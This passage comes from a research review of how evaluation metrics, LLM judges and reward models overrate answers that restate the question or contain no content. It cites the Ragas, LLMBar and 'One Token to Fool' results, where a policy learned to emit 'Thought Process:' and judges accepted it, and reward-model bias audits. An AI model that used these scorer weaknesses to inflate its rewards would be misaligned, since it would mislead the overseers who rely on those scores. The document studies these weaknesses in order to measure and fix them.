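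Answers that repeat the question can score too well on this measure, because repetition is the easiest way to make a question recoverable. A model could reconstruct the gardener's question almost word for word from "To stop your basil plant from wilting, there are several things to consider". It would more likely generate a question about when to water a plant from "Water it when the top inch of soil is dry". The table uses invented similarities to show how the scores might come out.

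| Answer | Similarity of three generated questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Echo alone | 1.00, 0.97, 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Watering advice alone | 0.84, 0.82, 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Echo followed by the advice | 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 | 0.96 |

In this example, adding the echo to the advice raises the score by 0.14, which is the overlap effect. The metric also doesn't distinguish the last answer from the first, although only one of them helps the gardener. The France example has the same problem. "France has a location and a capital" would probably lead the model to generate questions about both, so it could outscore the answer that correctly gives the location.

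Some of this reward for restatement is built into the method. Nobody could work out the question "tablespoon in cup" from the answer "16", so the metric gives a higher score to the well-formed answer "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup", even when the user can still see the question.

By design, the metric also does not measure whether the answer is true. In the documentation, "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores 0.917. If the year were wrong, a model would still generate a question about when the first Super Bowl took place, so the score should hardly change. Another Ragas metric, faithfulness, checks an answer's claims against the retrieved documents. It could catch a wrong date, but it has very little to check in an echo that makes no claims.

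### The safeguard for noncommittal answers

The 2023 paper describes no safeguard against empty answers, but later versions of the method include one. Under a prompt reproduced in GeneNetwork's *answer relevancy* log, the model must generate a question and also flag the answer if it is noncommittal (evasive, vague or ambiguous), such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure". According to NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation of the Ragas logic, the score becomes 0 if the model flags the answer every time it generates a question.

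This rule should prevent "I don't know how to stop your basil plant from wilting" from scoring well just because it contains the whole question. It may also catch "there are several things to consider", which is vague. But a single missed flag restores the full score. If a model flagged a vague answer 80% of the time and its decisions were independent, it would flag all three attempts only 51% of the time. In practice the decisions would be related, because they concern the same answer, so the true figure would probably be higher.

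An answer that confidently echoes the question is harder to catch. "You can stop your basil plant from wilting by making sure that it doesn't wilt" is useless because it is circular, but it is clear and not evasive. The prompt's definition doesn't include circularity.

Es and colleagues compared the metric with human judgments on 50 questions about recent events. For each question, ChatGPT wrote a normal answer and then another that it was told to leave incomplete. People chose the more relevant of the two, and the metric agreed with them 78% of the time. ChatGPT agreed with them 52% of the time when asked to score each answer from 0 to 10, and 40% when asked to pick the better answer. This is good evidence that the metric detects missing information better than those simple prompts did. But an incomplete answer still contains some information, so the test doesn't show how the metric scores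 an answer that only repeats the question.

*ARES* (2023) presents a competing system that trains separate judge models for each aspect of quality, and reports that its accuracy on answer relevance was on average 14.4 percentage points higher than that of Ragas. The average doesn't show which answers were misjudged, so restated questions may or may not have been among them. *ragR* (2026), a package for the programming language R, still uses the basic method of calculating answer relevance as an average cosine similarity.

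### Polished answers to a different request

An LLM judge usually sees the question and the answer together, but it can still overrate a well-written answer that doesn't do what the user asked. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with LLMBar, a set of 419 instructions, each with one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't.

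Zeng and colleagues designed 319 of these pairs to mislead a judge. For the largest group, they took an instruction and searched the same dataset for a closely related one. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the related one. For the gardener, this would mean comparing a plain answer about wilting with a polished one about how to stop basil from flowering. They then discarded the pairs that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand.

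GPT-4 chose the correct answer in 73.1% of the misleading pairs when the prompt only asked for the better one. Telling it to prioritize the instruction, along with some other general rules, raised this to 80.8%, and the best prompt reached 82.8%. Human experts agreed on 95% of a sample. With the same general rules, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.6% when it was asked to reason before choosing. Zeng and colleagues noticed that it often favored the more polished answer in its written reasoning.

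Several weaker judges did worse than chance. Those based on ChatGPT were at a particular disadvantage because the researchers had kept the pairs that ChatGPT tended to get wrong. Three reward and preference models chose the correct answer in only 31% to 38% of the misleading pairs.

These errors differ from an overlap effect because the wrong answer usually responds to different words. A judge that counted words from the instruction might do quite well, since an answer about wilting is more likely to say "wilting" than an answer about flowering is.

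The cases in LLMBar closest to echo are 92 pairs for which GPT-4 wrote the neighboring instruction, often by replacing a few phrases in the original. The wrong answer could then repeat much of the original instruction, as Jia and Liang's distractors did. But the correct answer could repeat just as much, and LLMBar doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of tone, format or detail.

### Empty openers

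*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on responses with no content, whereas even the wrong answers in LLMBar have some. The judges received a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and had to determine whether the response's final answer matched the reference. This should be easier than judging an answer without a reference.

The researchers discovered the problem in a failed training run, in which a judge supplied the rewards and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On new questions, 94% of the finished policy's responses were just "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of all its responses correct.

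In a further test, many judges evaluated ten responses that contained no answer, so every acceptance was an error. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks, and openers such as "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The test used five sets of questions, three of them in mathematics.

| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
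| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The highest figure in each row is for one response on one set of questions. For GPT-4o, that response was "Let's solve this problem step by step" on grade-school arithmetic, and for Claude it was a blank space on harder mathematics.

A blank space shares no words with any question, so shared wording can't have caused Claude's worst result. The openers are also the same for every question, so although "Solution" might look like the beginning of an answer, it repeats nothing specific to the problem. These judges can therefore accept an empty response that doesn't echo the question, but the experiment doesn't show whether an echo would make them accept it more often.

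Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges may solve the problem themselves and compare their own answer, instead of the response, with the reference. Removing the question from the prompt makes this harder. On grade-school arithmetic, removing it cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero, which fits the explanation. On a set of more general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must also be another cause. These results also complicate tests for echo, because a judge whose errors disappear when it can't see the question wasn't necessarily matching words.

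Asking judges to reason and taking a majority of five votes had mixed effects. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of general questions, but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on grade-school arithmetic. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the rate on the same arithmetic questions rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Echo does appear in the training data used to fix the problem. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to solve 20,000 problems step by step, kept only the first sentence of each response, and labeled it incorrect. Many of these sentences restated the problem. One began "To solve the problem" and then listed the mode, median and average that the question had asked for. After training on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty responses only 0.1% of the time on average. It hadn't just learned to reject everything, because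 it still agreed closely with people on ordinary responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. It probably learned to reject restated problems too, but the ten empty responses didn't test this because none of them was a restatement.

Research on judge biases has mostly focused on features other than echoing. In reviewing earlier work, Zeng and colleagues list answer order, verbosity, and a preference for the output of similar models. Zhao and colleagues add persuasive phrases that work on any question and nonsense strings that win comparisons. Neither list includes restating the user's question, though a preference for verbosity could reward an echo for its length.

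### Copying the request and copying the source

Overlap is harder to measure in summaries because a summary can copy words from the request or from the article. For example, a user may ask, "What does the article say about why basil wilts?" about an article that contains the sentence "Basil wilts when its roots sit in wet soil." The table gives the share of each summary's words that also occur in the request and in the article.

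| Summary | Words from the request | Words from the article |
|---|---|---|
| "Basil wilts when its roots sit in wet soil." | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| "The article explains why basil wilts." | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| "Soggy ground makes it droop." | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The first summary copies a sentence from the article and answers the question. The second is an echo, since it adds nothing to the request. A scorer that rewards words from the request would rank the echo first, while one that rewards words from the article would rank the copied sentence first. Both would rank the third summary last, although it is correct.

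Repeating the source has a purpose that repeating the request usually lacks. A summary has to preserve names, dates and figures, and rephrasing a sentence can accidentally change its meaning. A copied sentence is normally faithful, meaning that the source supports it, so overlap with the source is some evidence of faithfulness. A scorer goes wrong only when it treats copying and faithfulness as the same thing.

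The same words in a summary can match both the request and the article. If the user asks about "Fusarium wilt" and the article uses that term, a good summary will use it too. Testing for echo in summaries that answer a question would therefore require adding words from the request while keeping the amount of copying from the article fixed.

### Metrics that track copying from the source

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, examined whether faithfulness metrics measure more than copying. They used human ratings of news summaries from 16 systems, along with two metrics, FactCC and DAE, that use trained models to check whether an article supports a summary. They measured copying with Grusky and colleagues' density, which is high when a summary contains long stretches of the article.

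FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings and at 0.59 with density. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did, although it can't distinguish a true sentence from a false one with the same amount of copying.

These correlations don't prove that the metrics rely on copying. Even a perfect metric would correlate with density if summaries that copied more tended to be more faithful. Random errors in human ratings also lower any metric's correlation with them, and a count of copied words has no such errors.

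The researchers partly avoided this problem by looking at systems that were faithful (an average human rating above 4.5 out of 5) and copied relatively little (a density below 30). Their densities were fairly close together, so copying could do little to distinguish good systems from better ones. The table shows how often each measure put a pair of systems in the same order as the human ratings did.

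| Measure | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems with little copying |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC's method, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Similar systems are always harder to rank, which explains some of the drop, but random errors alone should not push accuracy below 50%. Ranking by density got more than half of these pairs wrong, so the system that copied more was usually the less faithful of the two. FactCC and DAE made about as many errors, as we would expect if their scores largely tracked density.

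For the metric in the last row, Durmus and colleagues added a second component that tried to predict a summary's density from the metric's internal representation. They trained the metric to judge faithfulness while making this prediction fail. The metric's correlation with density fell to 0.28, and its rankings improved in both columns. A version with the same underlying model but without the extra component got only 27.7% of the difficult pairs right, so the improvement didn't come from the choice of model. A score of 59.2% is still not far above guessing.

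The same study also looked at chatbot replies, but it did not measure how much a reply repeated the user's own message. For general quality, it compared metrics with the length of a reply and how predictable its wording was. For replies meant to draw on a Wikipedia article, it measured overlap with the article. Two metrics again correlated more strongly with density (0.51 for both) than with people's judgments (0.30 and 0.37).

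Later researchers have tried to control copying more directly. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) describes a metric based on sequences of three tokens, with more weight for the sequences that are most characteristic of a document. A metric like this needs some protection against summaries that copy the entire article, so it includes a length penalty. If $s$ is the length of the summary and $d$ the length of the document, the penalty is

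$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,20s/d - 10}}.$$

The length penalty multiplier is almost 1 for a summary a tenth as long as the article, 0.5 for one half as long, and almost 0 for a complete copy. The penalty would not lower the score of a one-sentence echo of the user's request, because the echo is far too short. The echo would score badly only if it shared few important sequences with the article, and a request that quotes the article's own terms could supply those sequences.

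## What reward models learn about the prompt's wording

Reward models influence how chatbots write more than most other scorers do, because developers use them to train chatbots. A reward model can learn to favor repeated wording even if the people whose choices it learned from ignored the repetition, but it is much less clear whether current reward models do this. The recent studies described below swapped the prompt, compared responses with hidden criteria and searched for unknown biases, but none added a restated question to a response and measured the change in reward.

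### How overlap can gain weight

Training makes people's observed choices as probable as possible under the preference formula given at the start. For a pair with rewards $r_c$ for the chosen response and $r_r$ for the rejected one, it reduces

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after the statisticians who proposed the underlying model of paired comparisons in 1952.

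Suppose that one part of the reward is $w \cdot o$, where $o$ is the response's overlap with the prompt and $w$ is a weight that starts at zero. After seeing one pair, training changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - p)\,(o_c - o_r),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The weight rises when the chosen response has more overlap than the rejected one and falls when it has less. If chosen responses have more overlap on average, the weight therefore starts to rise, whatever the reason for the difference.

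A reward model might learn to favor responses that restate the question even if the labelers don't care about restatement. In an invented example, labelers compare 100 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response restates the question and the other doesn't, and exactly one of the two is accurate. The labelers choose the accurate response 90% of the time, whether or not it restates the question. The restating response is the accurate one in 60 pairs, so they choose it in 54 of those pairs and in 4 of the other 40, or 58 times in all.

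| Data and model | Weight on accuracy | Weight on restatement |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 pairs above, model can't detect accuracy | None | 0.32 |
| The same pairs, model detects accuracy | 2.20 | 0 |
| Restating response accurate in all 100 pairs, model detects accuracy | Any two weights that add up to 2.20 | (see left) |

In the first row, the model best fits the 58% by giving restatement a bonus of ln(58/42), or 0.32 points. It learns to reward overlap even though overlap itself had no effect on the labelers' choices. The model would have learned the same weight if the labelers had ignored accuracy and chosen the restating response 58% of the time because they liked restatement.

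The last row is worse, because accuracy is available to the model there and training still doesn't favor it over restatement. The loss is the same whether the model puts all the weight on accuracy, all of it on restatement, or half on each. This is because the loss depends on how well the model predicts people's choices, and something that always accompanies the cause of those choices predicts them as well as the cause does. Collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, since only pairs in which the accurate response doesn't restate the question could separate the two.

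A real reward model has billions of parameters and no single weight for overlap, but the same reasoning applies to any feature it can compute from the prompt and response. Most models probably fall between the first two rows, because accuracy is hard to judge and shared words are easy to detect. The example also assumes that good responses restate the question more often than bad ones. None of the studies below measured whether this holds in real preference data.

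Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, also point out that a model can add the same amount to its score for every response to a prompt without changing the loss, because the differences between scores stay the same. The effect of restatement doesn't usually cancel out in this way, since two responses usually differ in how they restate the question. But if both responses in every pair opened by restating it, training would not teach the model how to score restatement, and how it scored a response without any would be largely a matter of chance.

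### Scoring responses under other prompts

*Poolwise* is mainly about choosing good training examples from responses to many different prompts, but it also tests how much reward models use the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took responses to 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated chatbot answers, and scored each response again as if it answered a different prompt. Some replacement prompts were chosen at random, some shared the most distinctive words with the original, and some were closest to it in meaning according to an embedding model. Another language model wrote the rest, which were either related tasks that asked for something else or paraphrases that asked for the same thing in other words.

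The table gives the average drop in score for six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Since the models use different scales, the unit is the standard deviation of each model's original scores. The last column is the average size of the change in either direction, so the average drop from paraphrasing can't be larger.

| Reward model | Random prompt | Similar words | Similar meaning | Related task | Paraphrase |
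|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 3.16 | 3.09 | 3.04 | 2.16 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Llama | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| URM | 3.25 | 3.11 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| DPA | 3.37 | 2.94 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 0.12 |
| Tulu-3 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.14 |

Five of the six models lower the score by more than three standard deviations when a response is paired with a random prompt. Paraphrasing the original prompt barely changes the score. If these models depended heavily on exact matches between prompt and response, paraphrasing should have lowered the score more. A second language model judged that 90% of the paraphrases kept the original task, and excluding the rest made almost no difference.

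Prompts with similar words reduce the penalty only slightly, which also suggests that shared words alone do little to raise the score. But the 519 prompts are varied, so most of them may not have a close match in the set. The prompt most similar to the basil question, for example, might be about repotting a fern and share only the word "plant".

The related tasks are more informative because the language model wrote them for each prompt. For every model except Tulu-3, substituting a related task lowered the score by between about half and 70% as much as substituting a random prompt. A response on the right subject therefore scores somewhat higher than an unrelated one, but far lower than one that does what the prompt asked. In another test, on fewer than 200 prompts, the researchers replaced a question with one that asked for only part of it, or with one that asked for more. These versions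 probably kept much of the original wording, yet they lowered the average score by 0.67 to 1.29 standard deviations, depending on the model.

To check whether the original prompts attract higher scores whatever the response, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same polite sentence, which thanked the user and promised to help. The original prompt then scored higher than four random ones about 20% of the time, as expected by chance, so the large penalties depend on the match between prompt and response. The evidence is weaker for the related tasks, because even with the fixed sentence, two of the models, DPA and Skywork-Llama, preferred the original prompt to them more often than expected by chance.

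We can learn little about echo from these tests because the response always stayed the same. A random prompt changes the subject, the request and the shared words together, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the penalty. A paraphrase changes only the wording, but it probably keeps names and technical terms, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski didn't report how far the overlap fell. Even a small overlap effect could matter. If two responses score 0.1 standard deviations apart, a bonus of 0.2 to the lower one for restating the question would reverse their order, and best-of-N selection keeps only the top response.

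### When the prompt counts for too little

Tulu-3 gives the prompt too little weight, which is the opposite of the problem that echo would exploit. Its penalty for a random prompt is about a third of the other models', and the penalty is no smaller when the prompt is for a related task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also estimated how closely each model's score for a response followed the human rating of its helpfulness. When random prompts replaced the correct ones, the coefficient fell from 0.47 to 0.02 for Skywork-Llama, but only from 0.40 to 0.31 for Tulu-3. Tulu-3 could apparently identify many of the better responses without the question, perhaps from their detail or fluency. On an older set of responses, its coefficient fell further, from 0.39 to 0.15, so its scores do depend partly on the prompt.

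The training method may contribute to the penalty. The researchers trained their own small reward models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and repeated each training run five times. For random prompts, penalties averaged 1.88 and 2.00 in models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They were about a third higher, at 2.51 and 2.75, in models trained to predict the human ratings directly.

Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the general level of the scores for each prompt, and in these experiments the Bradley-Terry models' scores varied more from prompt to prompt than the other models' scores did. This increases the standard deviation, so the same drop in points amounts to fewer standard deviations. In a rough calculation from the published figures, using only the variation within prompts, the Bradley-Terry models' shortfall shrinks from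 25% to 20% at the smaller size and from 27% to 12% at the larger. The choice of loss also doesn't fully explain the gap. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model learned to predict only whether a response had been chosen or rejected, its penalty was just 0.71, even without the Bradley-Terry loss.

A formatting error can make even a model that normally uses the prompt much less sensitive to it. The input format for most of these models includes a special marker at the end of the response. Without it, the penalty for a random prompt fell from 3.16 to 0.51 for Skywork-V2-Qwen3 and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM. Anyone measuring the effect of echo therefore has to reproduce the model's usual input format exactly, or they might miss a real effect.

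A reward model that hardly uses the prompt can't give a response much credit for repeating it, since the response alone doesn't show which words came from the question. It could still score typical echo phrasing, such as "there are several things to consider", higher or lower. More seriously, it may give a high score to a polished answer to a different question, as some judges did in LLMBar.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides a different kind of evidence that reward models respond to the prompt. The researchers had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores separated positive words from one another more sharply than negative ones. This pattern reversed with a negative prompt, and the researchers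 compare the reversal to framing effects in people.

A good scorer should react to a negative prompt, though, because it asks for something different. The result shows that the models take account of the prompt's meaning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. A single token also can't restate a whole question, though it can repeat one of its words. A model with 2 billion parameters ranked words like "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, not words from the question such as "greatest" or "thing".

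### Overlap with a hidden rubric

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, measured the words that preferred and rejected responses shared with a rubric, not with the prompt. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one response that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the second kind about 1.5, while both scored above 4 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

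The preferred responses overlapped the rubric about 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as the rejected ones. On questions about art and entertainment, for example, the ROUGE-1 score was 0.317 for preferred responses and 0.179 for rejected ones.

This isn't evidence that preferred answers repeat more of the question. Suppose the gardener's hidden rubric requires the answer to cover drainage and growing basil indoors. The sentence "Choose a pot with drainage holes and keep it indoors by a window" shares words with the rubric but none with the question, while the basil echo shares every content word with the question and none with the rubric. A response has to name a requirement to address it, so overlap with a rubric is partly a sign of useful content. Some of the overlap also occurs because the language model was given the rubric when it wrote the preferred response.

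In the main tests, the reward models received only the question and the responses, so they couldn't have matched words in the responses to words in the rubric. They could do so if the rubric were added to their input. When Ma and colleagues gave a language model the rubric and the user's history, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, while no model without them scored above 75.9%. Most of that gain is probably genuine, since the human raters clearly separated the two kinds of response. But a judge that only counted words from the rubric might also have done well.

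Ma and colleagues then tested whether reward models were choosing responses based on superficial wording. They had a language model paraphrase every response and gave the paraphrases to six reward models.

| Reward model | Accuracy, original responses | Accuracy, paraphrased responses |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 1B | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 62.0% | 62.8% |
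| InternLM2 1.8B | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| InternLM2 7B | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| InternLM2 20B | 59.7% | 60.0% |

No model's accuracy changed by more than 2.1 percentage points, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the models don't rely on superficial cues. This is reasonable evidence that particular phrases in the original responses didn't decide the results, but it doesn't rule out an influence of style more generally. Simple classifiers given only function words, or only features such as sentence length and punctuation, identified the preferred response 61% to 65% of the time. Several of the reward models did about as well, though the classifiers had the advantage of training on this benchmark.

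The paraphrasing test also can't detect an overlap effect that raises the scores of both responses in a pair. The effect would change accuracy only if one kind of response echoed the question more than the other, and Ma and colleagues didn't report how much either kind overlapped with it.

### What the bias audits looked for

Auditing a reward model with edited responses could answer the question directly. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) introduced a suitable method and applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on a leading benchmark. A language model reads groups of responses with their rewards and lists features that might be raising the scores. Other models then rewrite responses to add each feature, keeping the length and everything else as close to the original as possible. The strength of a bias is the average difference in reward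 between the versions with and without the feature, similar to the measure in *RATE*. If the feature were restatement of the prompt, this difference would be the overlap effect.

The search covered 20 topics and ended with 17 candidate biases, including triple spaces between words, the closing phrase "Hope this helps!" and unsourced quotations from officials. Ten of the 17 passed a strict statistical test on new prompts. In a follow-up, the researchers added false details to answers about events that never happened, which raised the reward by 2.52 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size means a 93% chance of being preferred. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which served as the judge of actual quality, preferred the versions with false details only 16% of the time.

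Restating the question is not among the 17. The researchers think their method probably hasn't missed any obvious and widespread bias. If they are right, a large overlap effect in this model is less likely, but the method could still miss restatement.

The search works best on features that some responses have and others lack. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting biases, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure" or "Certainly", and the search found them less reliably when almost all or almost none of the responses had the feature. If nearly every response to a topic restated the question, the search might have nothing to compare them with. The method also keeps a feature only when the reward model favors it and the judge disfavors it. If the judge also overrated repeated wording, the search would discard that bias. This is a realistic possibility, since GPT-4o often gave on-topic passages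 higher grades when the query appeared at the top.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty, the position of the correct answer, agreement with the user and similarity to particular language models' writing styles. It didn't test restatement of the prompt, but two of its results are relevant.

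A short opening can have a large effect on how reward models judge an answer. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. An opening that restates the question could plausibly change the reward too, though this experiment gives no indication of whether it would rise or fall.

Several newer reward models penalize length. Fein and colleagues compared correct math solutions of about 170 words with wordier versions of about 480. An older model favored the wordy versions, while several newer ones were less likely to choose a correct solution when it was wordy. In these newer models, restating the question might lower the reward by making the response longer, even if the repeated words themselves raised it. A test without a matched control would measure only the net result of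 the two effects.

Fein and colleagues came closest to testing echo in their experiment on agreement. They added a suggested answer to the user's message and kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it 24% to 63% of the time.

Because the suggestion contains the wrong answer, that answer both agrees with the user and shares more words with the prompt. Either could explain the higher reward. A message that rejected the wrong answer, such as "I know it isn't Sydney", would help separate the two explanations, because the response "Sydney" would still repeat a word from the prompt but would contradict the user.

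## Whether trained models learn to echo

Developers use reward models to choose between responses and to train new policies, and both uses can enlarge a small bonus for repeated wording, but that doesn't show that this has happened in chat models. Researchers have to compare models with people in similar conversations to show that models echo more, and measure the same model before and after training to show that training increases echo. To show that a reward for echo caused an increase, they have to change the reward and keep the rest of the training fixed. Several studies compare models with people, and a couple give mixed results on training. Almost all the evidence about causes comes from related tasks, such as summarizing an article or rewriting a search query.

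### How selection enlarges a small bonus

In best-of-N selection, a model generates N responses and a scorer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that quality and overlap with the prompt vary independently from response to response, that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that both follow a normal distribution. The scorer computes $S = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{overlap}$. If $m_N$ is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, selection raises any property $V$ of the response by an average of

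$$m_N \cdot \frac{\text{Cov}(V, S)}{\text{sd}(S)}.$$

For N = 16, $m_N$ is 1.77, and the standard deviation of $S$ is $\sqrt{1.25}$, or 1.12. Quality therefore rises by 1.58 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for a scorer that ignores overlap. Overlap rises by 0.79 standard deviations, so a response at that level repeats more of the prompt than about 79% of ordinary responses.

The loss of quality is modest. A perfect scorer choosing from only 11 responses would do about as well. The bias is hard to notice because the selected responses are better than average, and echo increases along with quality. With N = 100, quality rises by 2.24 and overlap by 1.12.

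The result depends on the assumption that quality and overlap are independent. The table shows what best-of-16 does under other assumptions.

| Correlation of quality and overlap | Scorer's bonus for overlap | Rise in quality | Rise in overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | None | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.53 | 0 |

The perfect scorer in the third row increases overlap more than the biased scorer in the second, because good responses tend to share more words with the prompt. In the last row, a biased scorer leaves overlap unchanged. Whether echo increases or stays constant after training is therefore weak evidence of whether the scorer rewarded it.

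Training with reinforcement learning has a similar effect to selection. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model, with a weight $\beta$. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the policy that does best under such a penalty:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the initial model and $r$ the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. If the reward is the score in the example, with quality and overlap independent, this policy raises average quality by $1/\beta$ and average overlap by $0.5/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, quality rises by 2 and overlap by 1. Halving $\beta$ doubles both. A real policy will run out of easy ways to improve an answer, and after that, repeating the prompt may be the cheapest way to gain more reward.

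### How much chat models repeat their users

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) calculated convergence scores for WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A score is positive when a message matches the kinds of words in the preceding one more often than chance would predict. For categories of style words, such as prepositions and negations, ChatGPT averaged 0.068 and its users 0.035. For nouns, ChatGPT's rate was more than three times the users'.

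Some of the difference in nouns could come from the roles in the conversation. Anyone who answers a question about basil has to mention basil, whereas the person who asked can reply "thanks" or change the subject. Roles explain the difference in style words less easily. In support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, which the study also covered, the human experts who answered questions had scores broadly similar to those of WildChat's users. However, these scores measure a general tendency to match the user, which includes more than echo. For example, a reply can use "not" because the user did without restating the question.

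A reply can also match the user's message without being influenced by it. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared the grammar of models' replies with that of replies people had given at the same point in a conversation. The models' replies overlapped more with the grammar of the preceding message but didn't show more conditional reuse, which is roughly the extra use of a construction because it has just occurred. A model could produce this pattern by using common constructions heavily in every reply. Similarly, a chatbot that writes "consider" in most of its answers will often match a prompt that contains "consider", even if the prompt didn't affect its choice of words.

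### Before and after training

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared people with the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of several models. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to respond to requests, usually from both written examples and preference comparisons. The table gives some of the results. A lower token novelty score means that replies reuse more words, and a higher score in the last column means that they reuse more proper nouns.

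| Source of the replies | Token novelty | Reuse of proper nouns |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.757 | 0.015 |
| Random baseline | 0.789 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 0.678 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.728 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3 70B, pretrained | 0.676 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.730 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 3 12B, pretrained | 0.670 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.760 | 0.052 |

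Instruction tuning reduced the reuse of words in general, bringing Gemma 3 12B to about the human level, but it made the models repeat names about two to four times as often, well above the human rate. So training's effect on repetition depends on whether researchers count all words or only names. Names are also the words most often worth repeating in an answer. Because instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, neither change can be attributed to preference comparisons alone.

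The most direct count of echoes comes from *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026), which introduces FLIP, a reward that is high when a language model can work out the instruction from the response. A policy might exploit this reward by restating the instruction, so the researchers counted echoes before and after training a 7-billion-parameter policy with FLIP. They used responses to IFBench, a test of how precisely models follow instructions.

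| Type of echo | Before FLIP training | After FLIP training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction, word for word | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Part of the instruction, word for word | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 34.3% | 35.3% |

The policy had already gone through preference training before the first count. If no response was counted in two rows of the table, the policy repeated or paraphrased the instruction in 69% of its responses, so a preference-trained model can echo a lot. Wang and colleagues write elsewhere that responses seldom begin by repeating the instruction. Both can be true, since a copied phrase may occur anywhere in a response, and a precise instruction may require certain words to appear.

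Word-for-word copying fell during training with FLIP, even though the training had no penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The researchers attribute this to the fact that restating the instruction adds little to the reward, because the guess still depends on the rest of the response. This is reassuring about FLIP, but they didn't count echoes in a policy trained with another reward, so any further training might have had the same effect. Nobody appears to have published such counts for a current chat model just before and after its preference training, the comparison that would best show whether that training increases echo.

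### Summarizers that learned to copy

The best-known case of preference training that increased copying comes from summarization. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. For each text, labelers picked the best of four summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on about 60,000 of these choices and used it to train the language model.

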